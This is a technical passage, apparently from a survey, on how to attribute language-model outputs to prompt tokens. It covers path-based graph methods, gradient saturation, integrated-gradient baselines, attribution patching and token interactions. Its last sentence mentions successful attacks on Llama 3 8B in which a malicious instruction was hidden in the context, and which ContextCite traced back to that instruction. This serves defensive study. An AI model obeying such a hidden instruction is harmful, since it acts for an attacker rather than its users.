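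Measuring total influence directly requires many sampled replies. With 100 replies for each version of the prompt, a success rate of 0.14 or 0.86 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. At that sample size, removing each token of a 500-token prompt in turn would take 50,000 replies, and a person or program would have to grade each one.

### CAGE and the sum over paths

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz proposed CAGE, which requires less computation and uses the part of the table that row attribution discards. CAGE runs an existing attribution method at every step and fills in the whole table, including the scores between generated tokens. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that each row adds up to 1. The result is a matrix A, in which entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight of an arrow from token j to the later token i.

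CAGE multiplies the weights along each path from a prompt token to the answer and adds up the products. In matrix form, the sum is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains the direct arrows, the second all paths of two arrows, and so on. The series ends because arrows only point forward in the text. The result is also the outcome of a random walk. Start at the answer and step back to an earlier token, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, until the walk reaches the prompt. A prompt token's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

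Take whole sentences as the units, as Walker and Ewetz do in their tests, and suppose that the table has these weights:

| Generated sentence | Passage | Question | "The director is Martha Coolidge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The director is Martha Coolidge" | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| "The answer is 4" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For the answer, row attribution gives the passage 0 and the question 0.4. CAGE also divides the generated sentence's 0.6 between the passage and the question, so the passage gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the question gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

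Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods: three that perturb the text, integrated gradients, and integrated gradients multiplied by attention. The main comparison used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on 500 examples each from MorehopQA and from Facts, a task where the model has to list some of the claims in its prompt. Two deletion metrics measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell as prompt sentences were removed in order of score. CAGE beat row attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on these datasets with smaller versions of the two models, and in all 40 on a set of arithmetic problems. The "up to 40%" average gain in the paper's abstract comes from another test, which checked whether scores were spread evenly over the sentences needed for an arithmetic problem. CAGE did better in 17 of those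 20 comparisons.

The results consistently show improvement, but its size varies. On Facts, one deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.305 to 0.215, and another from 0.185 to 0.184. The choice of base method can also matter more than the graph. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, CAGE improved integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412, while simply removing sentences and adding the rows scored 0.341.

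The tests also measure something narrower than CAGE is meant to estimate. They score the output the model originally wrote, and Walker and Ewetz describe no test in which the model writes a new one. In the Coolidge example, a deletion test that rescored only "4" would give no credit for finding the passage, while one that rescored the whole reply would, because the passage makes "Martha" more likely. Neither test would measure the fall from 0.86 to 0.14.

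### Are the path sums linear approximations too?

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE's graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and acknowledge that its equations assume a linear model of how influence spreads. The base attribution method can be nonlinear, but CAGE treats each arrow's weight as a constant, whatever happens to the other tokens.

That is sometimes harmless. In the Coolidge example, the passage raises the probability of the right name by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the right name raises the probability of the right answer by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The product, 0.72, equals the total effect.

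Now suppose the answer depends on two intermediate results. The passage supports each separately, again with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the original reply has both right. If the answer needs both results, it is right with probability 0.9 when both are right and 0.1 otherwise. Making either result wrong lowers the probability by 0.8, so each path contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the two paths add up to 1.44. If either result is enough for the 0.9, making one wrong changes nothing, and both paths contribute zero. The total effect of the passage is 0.72 in all three cases.

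| What the answer needs | Total effect | Sum over paths |
|---|---|---|
| One result | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both of two results | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Either of two results | 0.72 | 0 |

These path sums use unscaled removal effects. CAGE's scaling prevents totals such as 1.44, but it replaces the size of each effect with its share of the row's total. When the answer needs both results, each gets half of the answer's row. If nothing else in the prompt matters, the passage gets a score of 1, and it would get the same score if its effect on the answer were tiny. When either result alone is enough, the answer's row contains only zeros, so there is nothing to scale. In a real model, that row would contain small effects from unrelated tokens, and scaling would increase them until they added up to 1.

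Walker and Ewetz scaled the scores and removed negative ones because unrestricted values can grow or cancel along long paths. Their ablation on 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B partly supports this choice. With sentence removal as the base method, the deletion score was 0.186 for the full version, 0.212 without scaling, and 0.214 when negative scores were kept as well. With integrated gradients times attention, the corresponding scores were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so scaling made hardly any difference. A drawback of removing negative scores is that the explanation omits sentences that counted against the answer.

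Later path methods make similar assumptions. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) explicitly describes reasoning as linear propagation over a graph of attention weights, and uses the result to decide which tokens to reward in training. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) builds a matrix of contributions between pairs of tokens for models that read both images and text, so that evidence in an image can get credit for an answer it affects through intermediate reasoning.

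### Longer reasoning and conversations

The more a model writes before it answers, the more credit direct attribution gives to the model's own text. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools tend to credit intermediate thoughts instead of the original input and become extremely slow on long reasoning. Its method, FlashTrace, attributes the answer first and then the reasoning that received credit, one hop at a time. The paper reports that FlashTrace runs more than 130 times faster than existing methods and that even one such hop improves faithfulness.

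For some purposes, though, attribution should stop at the intermediate thoughts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat "thought attribution", attributing the model's final response to parts of its reasoning, as a separate task.

Liang and colleagues avoid separate hops by attributing the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. Their method, DeltaTrace, runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the tokens under study masked. A single backward pass then divides the difference between the two runs among the tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it uses slopes between the two runs instead of tangent slopes, and it adds rules for attention. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods, including FlashTrace, on 10 of 13 tasks under one deletion metric. That metric rescored the same fixed response that DeltaTrace attributes, so the test closely matched the method's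 target. The result is weak evidence of what the model would have written without the masked tokens.

Conversations with tools contain even longer chains. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on a health reason the customer gave and on an insurance field a tool returned much earlier. Direct attribution gives the highest score to the latest tool result, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist attributes the claim to earlier turns, then attributes those turns in the same way until it reaches the user or the system prompt. On one set of conversations, this raised the average share of original sources found by the two best attention-based scorers from 18% to 87%.

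These figures measure where information came from, which isn't always what influenced the model. Language models produced the reference graphs, which people partly checked, and Tang and colleagues say that matching these graphs isn't the same as matching the model's internal causes. For example, one of their controls only compares the meanings of sentences and never looks inside the model, yet its score on the same measure rose from 39.8% to 76.5% when they applied it recursively.

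### Scores from a different model

*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts by deleting the tokens with the lowest attribution scores. The scores come from a BERT encoder with 110 million parameters, while the models that receive the shortened prompts are Llama 3, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The encoder processes the prompt before any reply exists, so its scores can't account for the intermediate results a model later writes. For example, if a model needs a number only in the fourth step of a calculation, the encoder scores that number without any information about that step.

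Raiyan and colleagues bound the harm from deleting q tokens by a constant times the sum of the deleted tokens' scores, plus a term for joint effects that grows with q(q − 1). The bound assumes that a token's score limits the harm of deleting that token alone. But the score describes BERT rather than the model in which the harm occurs, and Raiyan and colleagues state in their limitations section that they did not verify that the two correspond.

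Their results vary widely by task. Keeping the top half of the tokens cost between 43 and 69 percentage points on mathematical problems, and Llama 3 8B fell from 78.6% correct to 14.6% with one of the two scoring methods, GlobEnc. On sentiment classification, GlobEnc cost at most 3.2 points and the other method, DecompX, between 8 and 33. Controls with random tokens and with the lowest-scored tokens show how much the ranking itself contributed. These are the results for o3-mini:

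| Task and scoring method | Highest-scored tokens | Random tokens | Lowest-scored tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, half kept, GlobEnc | 93.2% | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| Sentiment, half kept, DecompX | 64.1% | 89.3% | 69.6% |
| Mathematics, 80% kept, GlobEnc | 72.4% | 37.3% | 4.0% |
| Mathematics, 80% kept, DecompX | 85.0% | 38.1% | 4.5% |

The encoder's scores clearly help in three rows. In the DecompX row for sentiment, however, o3-mini does worse with the highest-scoring tokens than with a random selection or even the lowest-scoring tokens. The experiment can't show why. DecompX may have misjudged what mattered to BERT, or BERT and o3-mini may rely on different words. Testing the same scores on BERT would help separate these explanations. FrugalPrompt is also poor evidence about how gradient-based or surrogate methods perform on decoder-only models, because neither GlobEnc nor DecompX relies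 on gradients or a fitted surrogate here.

Using one model to explain another's output can still work, but the results need to be checked. Tang and colleagues used small open models to trace conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced. To check their results, they had each small model rewrite the assistant's turns and then trace its own text. Recursive tracing still beat direct attribution with every scorer.

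## How can a token matter when its gradient is near zero?

Gradient scores can mislead even for a single prediction with all the earlier text held fixed. In the function min(3a + 2b, 4), the hard cap made both gradients zero although both words mattered. Language models mostly contain functions that flatten gradually, so their gradients become small but not exactly zero. A model is saturated at an input if small changes to that input barely affect the output but a large change would affect it noticeably.

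### Two words that give the same answer

Suppose a prompt gives the answer to a question in two different sentences, and each sentence contains one word that reveals it. Let a and b be 1 when these words are present and 0 when they are absent. The model chooses between the right answer and a single rival, and the right answer's logit exceeds the rival's by

z = 4a + 4b − 2.

The target is the log-probability of the right answer, log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. With only two options, the softmax reduces to this function.

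| Words present | z | Probability of the right answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 99.8% | −0.0025 |
| One | 2 | 88.1% | −0.1269 |
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% | −2.1269 |

Removing one word lowers the target by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 2.12.

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.0025 when both words are present. Since z changes four times as fast as a, the target's slope in a is 4 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. Input times gradient multiplies this slope by a = 1, so it gives each word a score of 0.01.

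With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scales both words up together. At a fraction α of the path, z = 8α − 2, so the slope in a is 4 × (1 − σ(8α − 2)), which falls from 3.52 at the start to 0.01 at the end. The target rises by 2.12 along the path, and because the two words affect it identically, each gets half, or 1.06.

| Number | What it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | How fast does the target fall as one word starts to fade? |
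| 0.12 | How far does the target fall if one word goes and the other stays? |
| 2.12 | How far does the target fall if both words go? |
| 1.06 | What is one word's share of the rise from neither word to both? |

All four numbers are correct, but 0.01 is a poor estimate of the effect of removal. Removing one word has an effect more than 12 times as large, and removing both has an effect about 100 times the sum of the two scores. A user who expected the target to fall by 1.06 after deleting one word would also be wrong. Even measuring removal directly can mislead, since a developer who deletes words one at a time might decide that neither matters much.

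Pramanik and colleagues base part of their case for HETA on this gap between a tiny derivative and a large finite change. But the example has no causal mask or generated text, and the same calculation applies to a BERT classifier that assigns 99.8% probability to a label.

### Where saturation occurs in a transformer

In the example, the flat region comes from the softmax at the model's output. With a full vocabulary, the gradient of the log-probability of a generated token y is

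∇ log p(y) = (1 − p(y)) × Σ_w r(w) ∇(z_y − z_w),

where the sum runs over every other token w, and r(w) is that token's share of the remaining probability. If the model gives y a probability of 0.998, the first factor is 0.002, and every gradient score for that prediction shrinks accordingly.

This factor is the same for every token in the prompt, so it makes a heat map fainter without changing the ranking. It matters when a program adds up the scores for several generated tokens. Suppose the model generates "Martha" with a probability of 0.95 and later, after "Cool", generates "idge" with a probability of 0.999. The factors are 0.05 and 0.001. If a prompt token has the same effect on the logits at both steps, the "Martha" step contributes 50 times as much to the sum. An encoder that returns one label also has this factor, but there are no scores from other steps to add.

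Using the difference between two logits as the target removes the factor. In the two-word example, the target would be z itself, and input times gradient, removal and integrated gradients would all give each word a score of 4.

The attention softmax can also saturate. If only one position's key changes, that position's attention weight is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other positions. With a relative score of 6, the weight is 0.998. A different key that lowered the relative score to −6 would reduce the weight to 0.002, but the tangent at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.03.

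Saturated attention can change the ranking of tokens because it shrinks gradients along some routes through the model more than others. If a head puts nearly all its weight on "leaves" in the photosynthesis passage, the content it copies from that position still has a normal gradient, since the value vector is multiplied by a weight close to 1. But the gradient through the query is close to zero. If the word "photosynthesis" in the question directed the head to "leaves", that word gets almost no credit through the query, even though a different word might have directed the head elsewhere.

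Activation functions in the feedforward networks are a third source of near-zero gradients. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, is nearly flat for strongly negative ones. The gradient through an inactive unit is therefore near zero even if a larger change to the prompt would activate it. Encoders contain all these functions too.

### Layer normalisation

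Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to keep their size under control. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector x from each component and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors (1, 3, 5) and (2, 6, 10) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the output hardly depends on how long the input vector is.

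Normalisation can make input times gradient understate a token's importance. The dot product of a vector with its gradient is the rate at which the target changes as the vector is scaled up. If normalisation cancels the scaling, the dot product is almost zero. But replacing the vector with zeros would also make the normalisation's output zero, which could change the prediction completely.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that when scores are passed back through a normalisation step, their total is multiplied by ε / (ε + var(x)). With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about 1/100,000 of the total remains. Individual components can still have large scores, because positive and negative ones cancel in the sum. Residual connections carry part of the score around the normalisation steps, so in a full transformer the total is usually distorted rather than near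 zero. On one image classifier, the sums of the scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to equal.

Attention weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the tokens, so attribution scores can also count a joint effect more than once here, as input times gradient did with "very good".

Ali and colleagues then treated the normalisation's denominator as a constant in the backward pass, a change that takes one line of code per layer. To test the scores, they replaced every token in a sentence with an unknown-word token, restored the originals from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. These are the results on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative:

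| Order in which tokens return | Average probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 |
| Input times gradient | 0.847 |
| Same, with attention weights held constant | 0.855 |
| Same, with the normalisation's denominator held constant | 0.907 |
| Same, with both held constant | 0.908 |

Normalisation accounts for nearly all the improvement. But the uncorrected scores still rank tokens far better than chance, so the broken totals distort the size of the scores more than their order. The correction mattered less on longer film reviews, where it raised the result from 0.920 to 0.939.

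Decoder-only models share this problem, but it isn't specific to them, since the language tests all used classifiers. Llama models use a simpler normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square, and this too makes the output insensitive to the vector's length.

### The baseline of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets around saturation at the real input because its path starts at the baseline, where the slopes may be much larger. But its scores depend on the baseline the user chooses.

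In the two-word example, the baseline was a = b = 0. Suppose the user instead uses the embedding of a padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts, as the baseline. If this embedding lies a quarter of the way towards both words, z starts at 0 instead of −2, and the log-probability starts at −0.69. Each word's share then falls from 1.06 to 0.35, even though the model and the prompt are the same.

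*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that this can easily happen because a padding embedding is untrained, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. Enguehard proposes BERT's mask token, which replaced random words during training, as a more neutral baseline.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on comprehensiveness, which here measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-scoring 20% of words are removed. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) reports a fall of 0.248 for integrated gradients with a padding baseline, using DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on SST-2. Enguehard reports 0.445 with a mask baseline. Both papers report 0.112 for input times gradient, which suggests that their tests are comparable.

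| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | | 0.473 |

Decoder-only models are worse off than encoders here. GPT-2 has no mask token, and for models like it Enguehard recommends padding, which is the weaker baseline for integrated gradients.

### The path, and the number of points on it

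The method in the second row of the table tries to fix the path. A straight line from the embedding of "good" to the baseline passes through points that don't correspond to any word. The model never received such inputs in training, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles text. Sanyal and Ren therefore pick a real word near the current point, adjust its coordinates so that each one still moves steadily towards the baseline, and repeat. The adjusted points aren't real words either, but they are closer to real words than points on the straight line are. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23.

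Discretized integrated gradients beat the ordinary version in eight of nine combinations of three encoders and three review datasets. The choice of neighbouring words seems to explain only part of the improvement. On one dataset, a log-odds measure (where lower is better) improved from −0.45 to −0.83 with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and to −0.88 with the best selection rule.

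Enguehard's results cast doubt on the explanation too. With the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version on the word-removal test in all nine combinations, so much of the earlier gain may have come from compensating for a poor baseline. A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), keeps evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for vocabulary words near each one.

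Enguehard also worried that, because all the words fade together, the intermediate sentences on the path may mean something quite unlike the original. Sequential integrated gradients instead fades each word in turn while keeping the others unchanged, then rescales the results.

Sequential integrated gradients satisfies completeness separately for each word, so before rescaling, a word's score equals f(x) minus the output with that word masked. In the two-word example, each word would score 0.12. Masking each word directly would give the same scores with n + 1 forward passes for n words and no gradients, whereas sequential integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on every word's path. Scoring 2,000 of the longer reviews this way for BERT took about five days on one graphics processor.

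Sequential integrated gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on the word-removal test in seven of the nine combinations. The comparison didn't include plain removal, which the test also favours. The result is good evidence for using word removal to predict the effects of word removal, but it doesn't show that the gradients along the new path add anything.

Saturation also makes it costly to use too few points on the path, as the two-word example shows with evenly spaced points that end at the real input:

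| Points | Score for each word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.04 |
| Exact integral | 1.06 |

With one point, the method is input times gradient, and even with a few points it misses much of the steep region near the baseline.

Adding points to the path brings the total attribution closer to the change in the target, but it doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of tokens. When Enguehard raised the number of points from 50 to 250 for BERT on SST-2, the gap between the total and the change fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the word-removal score only rose from 0.345 to 0.352. Sanyal and Ren added midpoints to their own path, which reduced its numerical error from 4.9% to 1.9% but made the log-odds score slightly worse.

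All these experiments used encoders that classify the sentiment of English reviews. Enguehard suggests how to apply the sequential version to autoregressive models but doesn't test it on one.

### Attribution patching inside decoder-only models

Research on the internal parts of language models tests gradients on decoders more directly. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in and one that asks the same about Beijing. The researcher then runs the Barcelona prompt again, but replaces the activation of one component with its value from the Beijing prompt. A component might be a single neuron at one position, or the query vector of one attention head. The component's effect is the resulting change in the log-probability of "Spain".

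Each measurement takes a forward pass, and there may be billions of components. Attribution patching (AtP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect of n = (n_other − n_real) · ∂L/∂n,

where n_real and n_other are the component's activations on the two prompts, and L is the quantity that the researcher measures. It is the same tangent approximation as input times gradient, except that it replaces an activation with a value from another real prompt instead of zero.

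*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compares these estimates with the results of actual patching on Pythia models, which are decoder-only and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It focuses mainly on false negatives, meaning components with a large effect and a low estimate. These are harder to find than false positives, because patching the highest-ranked components one by one will expose a false positive, but finding a false negative could require patching every component.

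On the Barcelona prompt with the largest model, many of the false negatives were keys and queries. Patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if saturated attention caused the errors. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, removed many of the false negatives and takes less computation than two more forward passes.

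The other cause is cancellation between effects. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the tangent overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01. That is a tenth of the true total, even though neither route has a small gradient.

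Kramár and colleagues reduce this error with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, calculates a new estimate each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When two effects oppose each other, blocking a layer that carries one of them stops them from cancelling. GradDrop needs an additional backward pass for every layer in the model.

They give some evidence that cancellation was the cause. Of three neurons whose estimates improved greatly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

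AtP* is AtP with both repairs. Even without them, AtP found influential components with less compute than the other methods in the comparison, which included patching random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated prompts, where patching changes much more of the computation. False negatives were a small minority, but a researcher looking for every important component could still miss some, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

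These results are encouraging for gradients, but they are limited evidence about token scores. The study used few prompts and measured how well AtP ranked the components, not whether the estimated sizes were right. It also concentrated on small components, which Kramár and colleagues consider closer to linear than whole layers. Deleting an input token replaces the full embedding vector at its position, so the tangent may do worse there.

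Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments only on decoder-only models, but neither cause of false negatives involves the causal mask. Encoders also have attention that can saturate and layers whose effects can cancel.

### The size of the change

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, draw a general objection from these failures. People usually want to know the effect of removing a word or changing it completely, and a gradient can estimate that effect if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training optimises only the predictions, so it gives no reason to expect such near-linearity, and users may be unable to tell whether their model has it.

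The paper states two conditions for a faithful attribution. First, the scores must predict the observed effects of a chosen set of changes within some tolerance. When one word is removed from the two-word example, input times gradient predicts a fall of 0.01, but the actual fall is 0.12, so the method fails for any tolerance below about 0.11. Second, training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise, the measured effect may reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar input rather than the word's contribution.

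The objection about size is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how often the error is large. Madsen and colleagues offer no new measurements of gradient scores on ordinary decoder-only models. They also have a stake in the conclusion, because their team, Guide Labs, builds a model meant to avoid the problem. The AtP results show that a tangent can usefully predict the effects of large changes even in a model that wasn't trained to be linear.

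The second condition is a problem for removal as well as for gradients. A zero vector or a random token in the middle of a sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, whether a method substitutes it in one step or approaches it along a path. Guide Labs trained its model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so a prompt with a masked word resembles its training data. BERT's pretraining also included masked words, although fine-tuning it as a classifier often doesn't. A standard decoder-only model is trained on complete text and has no equivalent of the mask token.

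So the objection about size applies equally to encoders and decoders, while the objection about unfamiliar inputs is more serious for most decoders. But Madsen and colleagues are too pessimistic about what users can check. A user can remove each token from a particular prompt in turn and compare the change in output with the token's gradient score. For a 500-token prompt, this takes 501 forward passes. In the two-word example, the user would see the gap between 0.01 and 0.12, but not the fall of 2.12, which appears only when both words are removed together.

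## Why does one additive score per token miss what tokens do together?

Deleting words one at a time missed the fall of 2.12 in the last example because that fall depends on two words at once. Negation shows the problem more clearly, since one word can reverse the effect of another. Suppose the target is the log odds that a review is positive, measured from its value with both words absent, and that "not" and "good" change it as follows while the rest of the text stays the same:

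| Words present | Target | Best additive fit | Target minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| "not good" | −2 | −1 | −1 |

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. With v for the target, the interaction of two words is

v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither).

Here that is −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4. Adding the separate effects gives a target of 2 for "not good", which is 4 too high.

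The third column shows the linear surrogate that minimises the squared error over the four inputs, with a constant of 1, a score of 0 for "good" and a score of −2 for "not". The squared targets add up to 8 and the squared errors to 4, so the surrogate explains half the variance. The Shapley values match these two scores. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes after "not", which averages to 0. "Not" contributes 0 or −4, which averages to −2.

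In a heat map of these scores, "good" would look irrelevant, although adding it always changes the target by 2, raising it when "not" is absent and lowering it when "not" is present. A score of 2 for "good" would be right only when "not" is absent. Adding a third number for the pair solves the problem. The target is then exactly 2g − 4gn, where g and n are 1 when "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. But a 50-token text has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a complete list of interactions quickly becomes too long to compute or read.

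Some interactions depend on the units of the target. In the example with two words that gave the same answer, the interaction is about −1.88 if the target is the log-probability, but zero if the target is the difference between the two logits, because that difference is 4a + 4b − 2. The negation example already uses log odds, so changing from probabilities to log odds can't remove its interaction.

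### How attention makes tokens depend on each other

When a model processes "not good", an attention head at the position of "good" can read from "not", with a weight that depends on the query vector of "good" and the key vector of "not". Deleting either word removes the result. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask means that attention can combine the two words only at the position of "good" or later.

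The softmax also makes each word's contribution depend on unrelated words, because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to two words with values of 5 and −5, and gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its output is 4 − 1 = 3. If we delete the first word, the second gets all the weight and the output becomes −5.

We can still write the model's result for a particular text as an exact sum over tokens. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits a model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes its logits, into a part for each input token. In the two-word head, the parts would be 4 and −1. Leaving out one token's part and recomputing the next-word probability measures that token's importance.

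The method runs only one forward pass, so it has to use the attention weights computed with every token present. In the example, leaving out the first word's part gives −1, but running the head without that word gives −5. The decomposition is exact for the full text, but a token's part doesn't include the token's effect on how much attention the other tokens get.

Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely mainly on collocations (words that often occur together), and then on syntactic dependencies and on words that refer to the same thing. But a word that mostly directs attention elsewhere, as "photosynthesis" might in the question about leaves, could matter more than its part suggests, so these findings may understate its importance.

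### Can a transformer compute a plain sum?

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that transformers can't behave additively. They define an additive model as a constant plus a weight for each token, where the weight may depend on the token's position. They prove that no encoder or decoder without position embeddings, regardless of its number of layers, can match an additive model on every sequence up to a maximum length of at least two tokens. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

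The proof repeats a single token. If the text is "perfect perfect perfect", all three positions have the same value vector and each gets an attention weight of 1/3. The average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output is the same for one, three or ten copies. (With a causal mask, earlier positions average over fewer copies, but the result is the same.) The output of an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 rises by 1.5 with every copy, so it can't match the transformer's output.

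This argument relies on comparing texts of different lengths. The contradiction doesn't arise if an attribution method masks tokens instead of deleting them, because the length stays the same. For example, a head that gives ten positions equal weight outputs one tenth of the sum of their values, which is additive.

The proof also fails if the text starts with a special marker, as it does in BERT and many decoder-only models. Leemann and colleagues treat this marker as an ordinary token, but a marker followed by copies of "perfect" is no longer one repeated token. An attention head that weights all tokens equally gives the marker 1/2 when one copy follows and 1/4 when three copies follow, so the model can detect the length. The model could even recover the sum of the word scores. With k words, the head can output the marker's weight, 1/(k + 1), and the average score with the marker counted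 as zero, (w₁ + … + wₖ)/(k + 1). Dividing the average by the marker's weight gives w₁ + … + wₖ, and a large enough feedforward network can approximate this division.

Position embeddings also reveal the length. Leemann and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because the feedforward network would have to undo the softmax for far more possible sequences than a realistic network could represent. But a network that can divide doesn't have to store the answer for each sequence separately.

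Their experiments are more relevant to real models, because they used standard architectures with position embeddings. They generated texts from ten words with known weights, so that the log odds were exact sums of those weights, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify the texts. When a text repeated "perfect", the transformers gave almost constant outputs, while a simple fully connected network followed the sum. So the transformers failed to learn the sum even from data without interactions. These texts differed from the training data, though, in which only one word in 20 was "perfect".

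Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s. Its prediction is a weighted average of the values:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

A weighted average of token scores can describe some behaviour that a sum cannot. In one test, a four-layer BERT model gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To match the first two results, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM, which uses a weighted average, predicts −0.05, close to the model's actual output.

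SLALOM's advantage over a linear model was smaller for GPT-2, the only decoder-only model in the main comparison. On random texts made from the ten words, its squared error was 11% to 34% lower than the linear model's for GPT-2, depending on the number of layers, and 53% to 72% lower for BERT. SLALOM also can't represent the negation example. If "good" has a value of 2 and "not" a value of 0, their weighted average must lie between 0 and 2, but the target for "not good" is −2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

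The theorem gives little support to the broader claim that additive explanations of transformers must be inaccurate. It shows that an additive model can't exactly match a transformer on all texts, short and long, but it sets no minimum error for an additive model that only has to predict the transformer's output when parts of one prompt are missing.

### Sentences can be close to additive

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of prediction on generated text, mostly with sentences as the units. The method makes random versions of the prompt's context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each version, it computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This avoids interactions that arise only because probability levels off near its limits. ContextCite then fits a linear surrogate with LASSO,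 a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. The coefficients are the sentence scores.

LASSO works well here because a statement often depends on only a few sentences in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and they usually found few such sentences even in long contexts. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough to fit LASSO to a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

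The main evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, both decoder-only. For each new random ablation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the scores of the sentences that remained. They then compared the ranking of the ablations by these sums with their ranking by the response's actual probability. They describe the rank correlations as high. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat gradient norms, attention weights, text similarity and leave-one-out removal.

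An additive fit can have a high rank correlation with its targets and still miss an important interaction. In the negation example, the correlation is 0.71, even though the fit gives "good" a score of zero. Additive scores can still be useful for decoder-only models, especially when one sentence dominates. In 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B that used a malicious instruction hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked that instruction first 90 times.

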